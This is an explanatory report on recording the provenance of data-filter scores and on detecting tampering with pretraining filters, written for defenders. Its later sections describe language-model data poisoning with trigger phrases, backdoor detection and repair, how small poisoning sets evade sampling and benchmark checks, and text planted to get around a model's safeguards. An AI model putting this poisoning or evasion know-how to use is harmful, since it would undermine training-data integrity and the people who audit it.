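*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that comparing a student model's activations before and after training can reveal the trait it acquired. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student they tested from that student's weights alone, which would avoid the need to train several students.

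## How can developers know which model produced which scores?

If an audit or a test on a student model shows that an auxiliary data model is faulty, developers need to find every score the faulty model produced. Score provenance is meant to let them do this, but recording only the model's name is not enough, because one name can refer to different weights at different times.

### Names that can change and versions that cannot

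In July 2024, Hugging Face's repository for the FineWeb-Edu classifier had 18 commits (saved changes). Some only corrected documentation, but the weights probably changed too. The latest configuration file came from an upload labelled "7000" and the latest weights from one labelled "27000", which look like numbers of training steps.

Code that requests a model only by name normally gets the newest files on the repository's main branch, and the example code on Hugging Face's page for the classifier does this. The owner can also move a tag such as "v1.0.0" to other files, so Bandit, a security checker for Python code, has a test called *B615* that flags any download that specifies only a branch or a tag. A commit ID is the safe choice because it is computed from the repository's contents and always refers to the same files.

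*FineWeb-HQ-Classifiers*, a repository of quality classifiers from the Swiss university EPFL, now shows a single commit because a maintainer merged its whole history into one. A developer who had pinned an earlier commit may no longer be able to download it, so it is safer to keep a copy.

Developers cannot keep a copy of a model they use through a company's API. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a moving alias such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can redirect to a newer model, from a dated snapshot such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and users could not go back to the earlier version. Developers can avoid this problem by running an open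 model locally.

### Checksums and signatures

A cryptographic checksum, or hash, shows whether a saved file has changed. The SHA-256 function turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight in a model file gives a different hash, and there is no publicly known practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A developer can compute the hash when testing a model and again before each scoring run. If the two hashes match, the file is the same.

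A checksum on a download page gives little protection against someone who can replace both the file and the checksum. A digital signature gives more, because the publisher creates it with a private key and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing models. The signing program hashes every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens), then lists the hashes and signs the list. Verification would therefore fail even if someone replaced only the tokenizer.

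Publishers can sign files with their own keys or with Sigstore, a service that removes the need to protect a key for years. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), Sigstore confirms the publisher's identity, issues a short-lived certificate and records the signature in a public log. The log shows who signed a file, but not which site distributed it.

NVIDIA now signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. But a signature is useful only if someone checks it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing this check at download is still manual. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announces a plan for adopting signatures in stages. Organisations first sign their models, then add chains of signatures that trace each model's origins, and finally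 add structured attestations (signed statements in a standard format).

These methods show which files a developer has and who published them, but not whether the model makes good decisions. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that a hash contains no information about the training that produced a file, and that someone who controls the training cluster can give a tampered model valid attestations. Pinning also doesn't correct honest mistakes. If NVIDIA had pinned and signed the classifiers that gave high scores to translated advertisements, the classifiers would still have given those scores, although a good record would have made the affected pages easier to find.

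### The signed file may not be the one that runs

Large annotators need a lot of memory, so developers often run quantized copies, which store each weight with fewer bits. A signature on the original weights does not cover these copies, and someone other than the signer often made them.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories that offer models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None recorded the full build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, and only 19 stated which release of the quantization software had made the files. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate eight quantized files, from four repositories that gave more information, using the published weights. The model pages did not give enough information to reproduce any of the files in the most popular 4-bit format. After the researchers supplied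 two missing settings, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on one common type of processor.

Liu and Tsai also note that a signature on the quantized copy shows who made it, but not that it is a faithful copy of the original. To trace scores to the model that produced them, the developer should record the hash of the file that actually ran.

### An example record

Suppose a classifier like FineWeb-Edu's gives a lesson a score of 2.504. This rounds to 3, so the lesson passes. The table shows a record of this score, and how a second run could reject the same lesson if the developer had not recorded that field. (The values are invented.)

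| Field | Recorded value | What might differ in a second run | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document hash | 9c1e… | A newer extraction tool leaves the site's menu in the text | 2.41 |
| Weights hash | 41d7… | The model's name now leads to retrained weights | 2.36 |
| Tokenizer hash | b806… | Another tokenizer splits technical terms differently | 2.47 |
| Code commit | 7f3a2c1 | Older code removes headings before scoring | 2.44 |
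| Annotator's prompt | e52b… | A colleague retrains the classifier on labels from a reworded prompt | 2.39 |
| Numerical precision | 32-bit | A 16-bit format rounds the score | 2.500 |
| Truncation length | 512 tokens | The classifier reads only 256 tokens and misses the exercises | 2.28 |
| Threshold | 3, after rounding | Someone compares the unrounded score with 3 | 2.504 |
| Date | 14 November 2026 | A later driver update slightly changes the arithmetic | 2.498 |

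The precision row depends on how bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, rounds scores. Between 2 and 4, it can represent only multiples of 1/64, or about 0.016, so every score from about 2.492 to 2.508 becomes exactly 2.5. Python rounds a tie to the nearest even number, here 2, so Hugging Face's example code would reject the lesson. A copy of the model card for a similar model, NVIDIA's *nemocurator-fineweb-nemotron-4-edu-classifier*, has example code that uses bfloat16 but labels any score of at least 2.5 as high quality, so the lesson would pass.

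Two developers can also get slightly different scores from the same model weights because their software has different defaults. Hugging Face's example code truncates long documents without specifying a maximum length, so the limit depends on the tokenizer's settings. NVIDIA's *fineweb edu*, a documentation page for a tool that runs the same classifier, lists mixed precision (16-bit arithmetic for some steps) as the default.

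If an annotator scores documents directly, the record should also include the settings that control how it generates text. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends logging the full prompt, the temperature (which controls randomness), the output length limit, the random seed and the model's stated reasoning. It also advises keeping earlier versions of the prompt, since small revisions can change many labels.

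Most of the record is the same for every document in a run, so developers can store that part once and save only a hash and a score for each document. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so hashes for the 38.7 billion documents that passed Olmo 3's rule-based filters would need about 1.2 terabytes.

### Rounding differences and tolerances

Even with a complete record, a second run may not give exactly the same score. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, which brings the total to 1.01. A different batch size, processor or driver can change the order of operations inside a model.

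A developer can set a tolerance by scoring a reference set several times with the same weights, on each kind of hardware and at each batch size the pipeline uses, and noting the largest difference between scores for the same document. If that is 0.02, a larger difference after a software update suggests that something other than rounding has changed. With a cut-off of 2.5, rounding should only be able to change the decision on documents that score between 2.48 and 2.52. If 0.4% of a billion documents fall in that range, rounding could affect up to 4 million decisions. The developer can accept this or score those documents again at higher precision.

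Annotators that give whole-number scores need a different tolerance, because a tiny numerical difference can change a 2 into a 3. The developer can rerun an unchanged annotator and count how many scores change. If 2% of scores change between identical runs, a 2% change after an update is not evidence of a new problem.

### Re-scoring a fixed set after every change

A tolerance shows whether scores have changed, but not whether they are better or worse. For this, developers can re-score a fixed set of documents that human annotators have labelled. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, provide a detailed protocol for researchers who label text with language models:

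1. Choose about 100 documents, of which 60% are clear cases, 30% are near a boundary between labels and 10% are unusual.
2. Save the set with its SHA-256 hash, and never edit it.
3. Measure the model's agreement with human labels, using Cohen's kappa.
4. Repeat the measurement whenever the provider, model version, precision, hardware or generation settings change.
5. Continue if kappa has changed by less than 0.05. Otherwise, pause to find the cause or return to the old version.

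In a sample log, a model update lowers kappa from 0.68 to 0.65 and passes, while a switch to another company's model lowers it to 0.52 and fails. *OLAF* (2025) recommends a similar test with 50 to 100 items and also compares how often the model gives each label before and after the change.

A limit of 0.05 is very strict for such a small set. If human annotators would keep exactly half of *n* documents, agreement by chance is 50%, and

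kappa = 2 × (share of documents on which model and humans agree) − 1.

Each document therefore changes kappa by 2/*n*, or 0.02 for a set of 100, and a net change of three documents is enough to pause work. If an update changes ten decisions, each as likely to correct an error as to introduce one, there is a 34% chance that work will pause, even though the new version is no worse on average. With 1,000 documents and 100 changed decisions, the chance is only about 1%. Camuffo and colleagues suggest that 30 to 50 items can be enough for simple labels, but with 50 items a net change of two would exceed the limit.

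Kappa can also stay the same while many decisions change, because corrections and new errors can cancel out. Developers should therefore compare the new scores with the old ones as well as with the human labels.

### Annotators that change without notice

A provider can update a hosted model without announcing it, so a developer may not know when to repeat the test. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) suggests mixing documents with known human labels into the model's normal work at a steady rate. These documents and their labels never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the model's scores and the human labels must come from the model.

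Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score causes too many false alarms. When Li did this at the 5% level, the test raised an alarm in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead multiplies together one factor per re-scored document:

*M* = (1 + λ₁(*q* − *g*₁)) × (1 + λ₂(*q* − *g*₂)) × …

*g* is the gap between the model's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and *q* is the average of *g* at the start. The weight λ depends only on earlier results. If the model has not changed, each factor averages 1, and the chance that *M* ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks. A second product with the opposite sign detects changes in the other direction, and the threshold rises to allow for running several tests. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method detected the change in all 60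 runs.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a more direct solution, in which providers sign every output together with hashes of the prompt and the model's weights. A developer could then save the signature with each score. The proposal is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard. Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed outputs this way.

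### How often do versions go unrecorded?

*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) checked 640 papers that used language models for software engineering. In 32.2% of them, the version of a model, dataset or software library was missing or unclear. The figure was 39.0% for papers from 2024 and 40.8% for those from 2025. Half of the 34 papers from 2025 with a badge showing that they had shared their materials had this problem. These figures include missing dataset and library versions as well as model versions, and the recent papers come from only three leading conferences, so the trend is uncertain.

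Mahmoudi and colleagues looked at code instead of papers. Their detection tool found calls that did not pin a model version in 72 (36%) of 200 open-source systems that use language models. In a manual check of 23 such detections, 22 were correct. The tool also found calls without an explicit temperature in 36.5% of the systems. Neither study covers the private pipelines in which companies filter training data.

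Open data pipelines record some of what a developer would need. Each row of Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu* has a document ID, the web address, the crawl, the path of the archive file, and both the raw and rounded scores. Users can apply a stricter threshold to the raw score without rerunning the classifier. But no column gives the classifier's version or numerical precision. NVIDIA's tool is similar. By default, it outputs a label, a raw score and a rounded score, and the documentation page *stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu* identifies the classifier by its repository name.

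### Content that changes behind a link

A complete record of the model does not help if the document has changed since the model scored it. This is a particular problem with datasets distributed as links, such as LAION-5B. Suppose a page with a good lesson scores 3.2, and the site's owner later replaces the lesson with advertisements. Anyone who then downloads the dataset's pages gets the advertisements with a score of 3.2. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an outside data source can change this way without a new version number to alert its users.

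Publishing a hash of the exact content that the model scored lets users check their own downloads against it and discard or re-score anything that does not match. The hash has to come from the same download as the score. LAION computed its image hashes only after releasing LAION-5B, so a match shows that an image has not changed since it was hashed, but not that it is the image LAION's classifier scored.

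Exact hashes also fail to match after harmless changes, such as a new date at the bottom of a page. Hashing only the extracted main text avoids some of these mismatches, as long as everyone uses the same version of the extraction tool. FineWeb-Edu avoids the problem by distributing the text itself, and the archive path lets users find the original page as Common Crawl saved it.

Sharif's draft also describes how to protect a whole corpus with one signature. The developer hashes every document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until a single hash remains. Changing any document changes the final hash. To prove that a document was in a corpus of a billion, the developer needs to reveal only about 30 other hashes, since 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. An outside auditor could use those hashes to confirm that a document belongs to a closed dataset without seeing the rest of the dataset.

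## Which checks would detect deliberate tampering?

Someone who tampers with a filter may want it to reject documents on one subject, or to accept documents it should reject. Either way, the filter still treats almost every page normally, so most samples and scores will look fine. An audit would need to look for wrongly removed documents among the rejected ones and wrongly admitted documents among those kept.

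### A subject goes missing

Suppose a filter keeps 1 billion of the 10 billion documents in a pool and rejects the other 9 billion. The pool contains 200,000 documents about one subject, such as a chemical spill in a particular region. An intact copy of the filter would keep about 10% of them, as it does for similar subjects. The tampered filter keeps none, so 20,000 of the 9 billion rejects are there only because of the tampering. (All these numbers are invented.)

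An ablation run would almost certainly miss this. A benchmark with 14,000 questions, about as many as MMLU, might include five on the subject. If the model went from answering all five correctly to missing them all, its score would fall by 5/14,000, or about 0.04 percentage points. If scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer would need about 6,000 runs per filter to distinguish that drop from chance. Even the far broader removal that O'Brien and colleagues tested barely changed general scores.

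Reading a random sample of rejected documents is hardly better. A sample of 1,000 has about a 0.2% chance of including any of the 20,000. Raising that chance to 95% would mean reading 1.3 million documents, which would take one person 11 years of full-time work at one minute each. A reader who did find one would probably not see it as a sign of tampering, because if 5% of the filter's rejections are ordinary mistakes, the sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 other false rejections.

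Sampling documents on the affected subject gives a clear answer, but someone has to think of that subject first. The developer searches the unfiltered pool for documents about the spill, picks 200 at random and checks how many the filter kept. At the normal rate of 10%, the filter would keep about 20, and the chance of it keeping none would be 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion.

### Comparing retention rates across many subjects

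Software can check many subjects at once, even when the developer has no prior suspicion about any of them. The developer groups the whole pool by subject and compares each group's retention rate with the rate expected for it. Some pipelines already produce suitable labels, such as Olmo 3's 24 topics.

But broad topics would hide the missing subject. The table shows what happens in the example if the groups are the same size and all 200,000 documents fall into one of them.

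| Groups | Documents per group | Retention rate of the affected group | Groups flagged by chance at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 417 million | 9.995% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10 million | 9.8% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 8% | 500 |
| 50,000 | 200,000 | 0% | 2,500 |

The change is too small to notice with 24 topics but obvious with 50,000. However, testing 50,000 groups at the 5% level would also flag about 2,500 in which nothing is wrong. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing 5% by the number of groups, so a result counts only if its probability by chance is below one in a million. A group with none of its 200 documents kept would still easily meet that threshold.

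The correction adds more to the number of documents needed when the evidence is weaker. Suppose the tampered filter removes only half of the documents it should keep, so that retention falls from 10% to 5%. A developer who tests one subject needs about 180 documents for an 80% chance of detecting this, while one who tests 50,000 subjects needs about 1,000 documents per subject. Tampering may become undetectable when a subject is very small. If the pool has only 100 documents on a subject, the probability that an untampered filter would keep none of them is about 1 in 38,000. That is convincing evidence if the developer suspected that one subject, but among 50,000 subjects of that size, one or two would probably lose all their documents by chance.

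Real differences in how much a filter keeps from each subject are a bigger problem than chance. A filter for educational text may keep 30% of pages about algebra and almost none about celebrity gossip, as its developers intended. Each group therefore needs its own expected rate, which could come from an earlier version of the filter or from an independent classifier. Retraining a filter shifts the rates of many groups, so a significance test may flag thousands of harmless changes. Developers can instead rank the groups by the size of the change and read documents from the top 50. A subject that fell from 10% to zero should be near the top.

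Comparing retention rates cannot show why a rate is low. *Position* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese AI companies use keyword lists to filter out information they consider problematic. This is deliberate but isn't tampering, because the filters follow their developers' criteria. An outsider who saw only the retention rates could not distinguish it from tampering.

### A few hundred admitted documents can be enough

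An attack can succeed even if a filter admits very few malicious documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

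In the largest model's training data, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the tokens. If a corpus has 1 billion documents and 250 of them are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 0.025% chance of including one. Average benchmark scores would not reveal the tampering either, since a model like this behaves normally until it encounters the trigger phrase. Both checks get weaker as corpora grow, because the harmful documents become a smaller share of the total while their effect stays about the same.

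The figure of 250 comes from one simple behaviour in models much smaller than today's largest, and it is not universal. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's sensitivity depends on its size and on how far training has progressed. Developers still cannot count on clean data to dilute the harm. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that dilution can strengthen the effect in fine-tuning.

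A filter meant to stop such documents would have to catch nearly all of them. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, estimate that a filter that catches 99.9% of harmful documents would still let enough through if they made up only 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token corpus before filtering. Tampering that lowered the catch rate from 99.9% to 99% would let through ten times as many, but would hardly change the filter's overall accuracy.

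Retention rates can also reveal unwanted documents that a filter lets through, if those documents share something, such as a phrase or a website. Suppose a filter normally keeps 10% of documents but keeps all 11 that contain a certain phrase. If the documents are otherwise unrelated, this is statistically significant even after correcting for tests of a billion phrases. But many phrases have high retention rates for harmless reasons, such as appearing at the bottom of every page of a good encyclopaedia, so developers would need to look for phrases that only this filter favours. They would still miss a filter that instils a trait through its selection as a whole, without admitting any document that looks bad.

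### Ordinary filters do not test whether content is correct

Defective documents can get into a corpus even if nobody has tampered with the filter. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested the output of Poison Fountain, a service that gives AI crawlers deliberately flawed text and code. Three researchers checked 164 of its code files by hand and found that 109 had defects, such as broken logic or calls to nonexistent functions.

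The team ran the service's code through the filters for StarCoder2, a model for programming. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. About 66.5% of the code was defective before filtering and 65.2% afterwards. The filters check whether a file looks like normal source code, and nearly all of these files do.

The results for text varied much more. The table shows the percentage of documents that each pipeline kept.

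| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

FineWeb's filters removed 87% of the flawed text, but for reasons unrelated to its flaws. Across the pipelines, most removals came from a rule that most words must contain a letter, which removes genuine technical documentation even more often. Quality classifiers were no better at recognising errors. The FineWeb-Edu classifier gave the flawed text a slightly higher average score than it gave ordinary FineWeb pages (1.21 against 1.14).

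This test covers only one pipeline for code, and it assumes that someone uploads the flawed files to public repositories. Filters can also catch planted documents that look odd. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), an ordinary quality classifier from NVIDIA rated all the planted documents as low quality, but the researchers had not tried to make them look natural.

Finding defective code in a corpus is not evidence of tampering. Developers need other tests to keep defective code out, such as running the code or checking that the functions it calls exist. Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for human review here. When Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same criteria as the human annotators, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from a kappa of 0.16 to 0.57. The humans' agreement with each other was 0.92 on a similar scale.

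### Planted test documents

Banerjee and Aarne recommend mixing known bad documents into the data and checking that the filter rejects them. Developers can also mix in good documents on subjects that someone might want to suppress, and check that the filter keeps them. Running these tests after every update would quickly expose a filter that had become worse in general.

Showing that a filter is good enough takes many documents. If it rejects all of 3,000 planted bad documents, the developer can say with 95% confidence that it catches at least 99.9% of documents like those. This doesn't rule out tampering, because a filter altered to make an exception only for pages with a certain cue will still pass if none of the planted documents contains that cue.

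### What a second classifier adds

A second classifier can help even if nobody knows the cue, because it is unlikely to make the same exception. But simply counting disagreements would not work. If two classifiers each keep 10% of a pool and both keep the same 3%, they disagree about 14% of it. In a pool of 10 billion documents, that is 1.4 billion disagreements, and the tampering in the removal example would add at most 20,000.

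The developer can detect the missing subject by looking only at documents that the second classifier keeps. The first classifier normally keeps 30% of those, since 3% is 30% of 10%, but it keeps none of the ones about the chemical spill. If the developer already suspected that subject, nine such documents would be enough for a significant result at the 5% level. A search across 50,000 subjects would require 39.

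This check fails if the two classifiers share the part that someone tampered with, such as an annotator or an embedding model. Requiring both classifiers to accept a document would block any document that depends on an exception in only one of them, but not false, well-presented text that both would accept even without tampering.

### Paired inputs and unknown cues

Developers who suspect that a filter responds to a particular name or phrase can test this with paired inputs. They take pages that the filter rejects, add the name or phrase to a copy of each, and see whether the decision changes. If it changes on nearly every page with that phrase but not with similar phrases, the phrase is very likely the cause.

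The method is weak when there is no suspected trigger to test. If none of the 400 pairs in a suite flips, the flip rate is below about 0.75% at 95% confidence, but only for the kinds of edits in the suite. An edit that comes close to the real trigger may not reveal it. In one experiment, Souly and colleagues taught models to switch from English to German after a certain phrase, and the models stayed in English when given a similar one.

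*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme by the US intelligence research agency IARPA that tested many ways to search for unknown cues. One approach looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights. It works best on small models and when comparable models are available for reference. Another, trigger inversion, works backwards from a model's behaviour to a cue that could cause it. It takes more computation but was arguably the most successful.

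These methods should work better on data filters than on large language models, because filters are often small and a developer can train many clean copies of one for comparison. But IARPA's programme did not test pretraining filters, and its detectors often needed retuning for new kinds of models.

Tampering may be harder to detect when its cues work only some of the time. The four best detectors in one round perfectly distinguished tampered language models from clean ones. On a set that included 12 models with less reliable cues, the same detectors' results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. But less reliable cues made little difference in a round with question-answering models.

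The detectors also raised false alarms about clean models that had learned misleading shortcuts from their training data. Such a false alarm may still be useful for a data filter, because developers would want to fix a classifier that accepts any page with a certain harmless phrase, whether or not someone tampered with it. The programme found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining detectors from one team.

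Not knowing the cue also makes repairs harder. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 language models by adjusting their internal activations. The method worked better when they built the adjustment from the cue, which a real user would not know. Training a new small filter from trusted labels is probably simpler than repairing the old one.

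### Faults that are older than the checksum

A checksum would reveal that someone had replaced a filter after the developers tested it, however few documents the change affects. But if the filter was already faulty when they recorded the checksum, later checks will only confirm that it hasn't changed.

A malware scan of the model file may miss deliberate tampering. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) calls such scans a first line of defence, but explains that a hidden behaviour in a model's weights involves no malicious code.

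Retraining the filter can reveal some faults that were present before the developer downloaded it. A classifier like FineWeb-Edu's takes little compute to train once the labels exist, so a developer with the labels and training code can train a new copy and compare its decisions with those of the downloaded one. If the two differ mainly on one subject, someone may have changed the weights after training. If the fault comes from the labels, the new copy will have it too. To find it, the developer needs new labels from a different annotator model or from people, at least for a sample of each subject.

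Records of who changed what can help narrow down when a fault appeared. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve every change to a filter and that developers keep logs nobody can alter. Those measures cover a company's own work, but not the models it downloads. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, say developers have no established process for measuring the risk of using datasets and models from others.

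### How likely is a tampered filter?

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of anyone tampering with a pretraining filter. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because most companies don't publish their filters or the documents they reject, and even insiders would find narrow tampering hard to notice.

There are public cases of people planting text for models to train on. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher who placed text in public code repositories, which later allowed users to get around the safeguards of DeepSeek R1. They consider planting public text relatively easy because it requires no access to the company training the model, but the person planting it cannot control whether it gets through the filters.

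*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) used simulated comments on web pages to estimate how often planted comments would get through filtering. The filters kept 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments, so they hardly distinguished between the two. When the estimate also counted pages that don't allow comments or lose them during text extraction, the overall rate was about 0.13% of pages, which could still be many pages across the web.

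How much harm this does is less certain. In one experiment by Graf and colleagues, planted text raised by 19 percentage points the share of test cases in which models with 1.3 billion parameters favoured one company over its rival. After fine-tuning on clean data, the increase was only 2.6 points. But in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), planted behaviours survived several stages of clean training after pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not test whether planted behaviours survive such training.

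An attacker who wants to get harmful documents into a corpus would probably use a simpler route than tampering with a filter. Existing filters already let many such documents through, so there is little reason to take the extra risk of changing one. This argument is much weaker for removing documents. Adding text to the web cannot make a subject disappear from a corpus, but a tampered filter can, and people seldom read the documents it rejects.

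Developers who can take only a few precautions should therefore compare retention rates by subject and check file hashes. The comparison would also find accidental bias, like that of C4's blocklist. Neither precaution does much against planted text. For that, Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text of a page, and comparing successive crawls to find pages where new comments have appeared.
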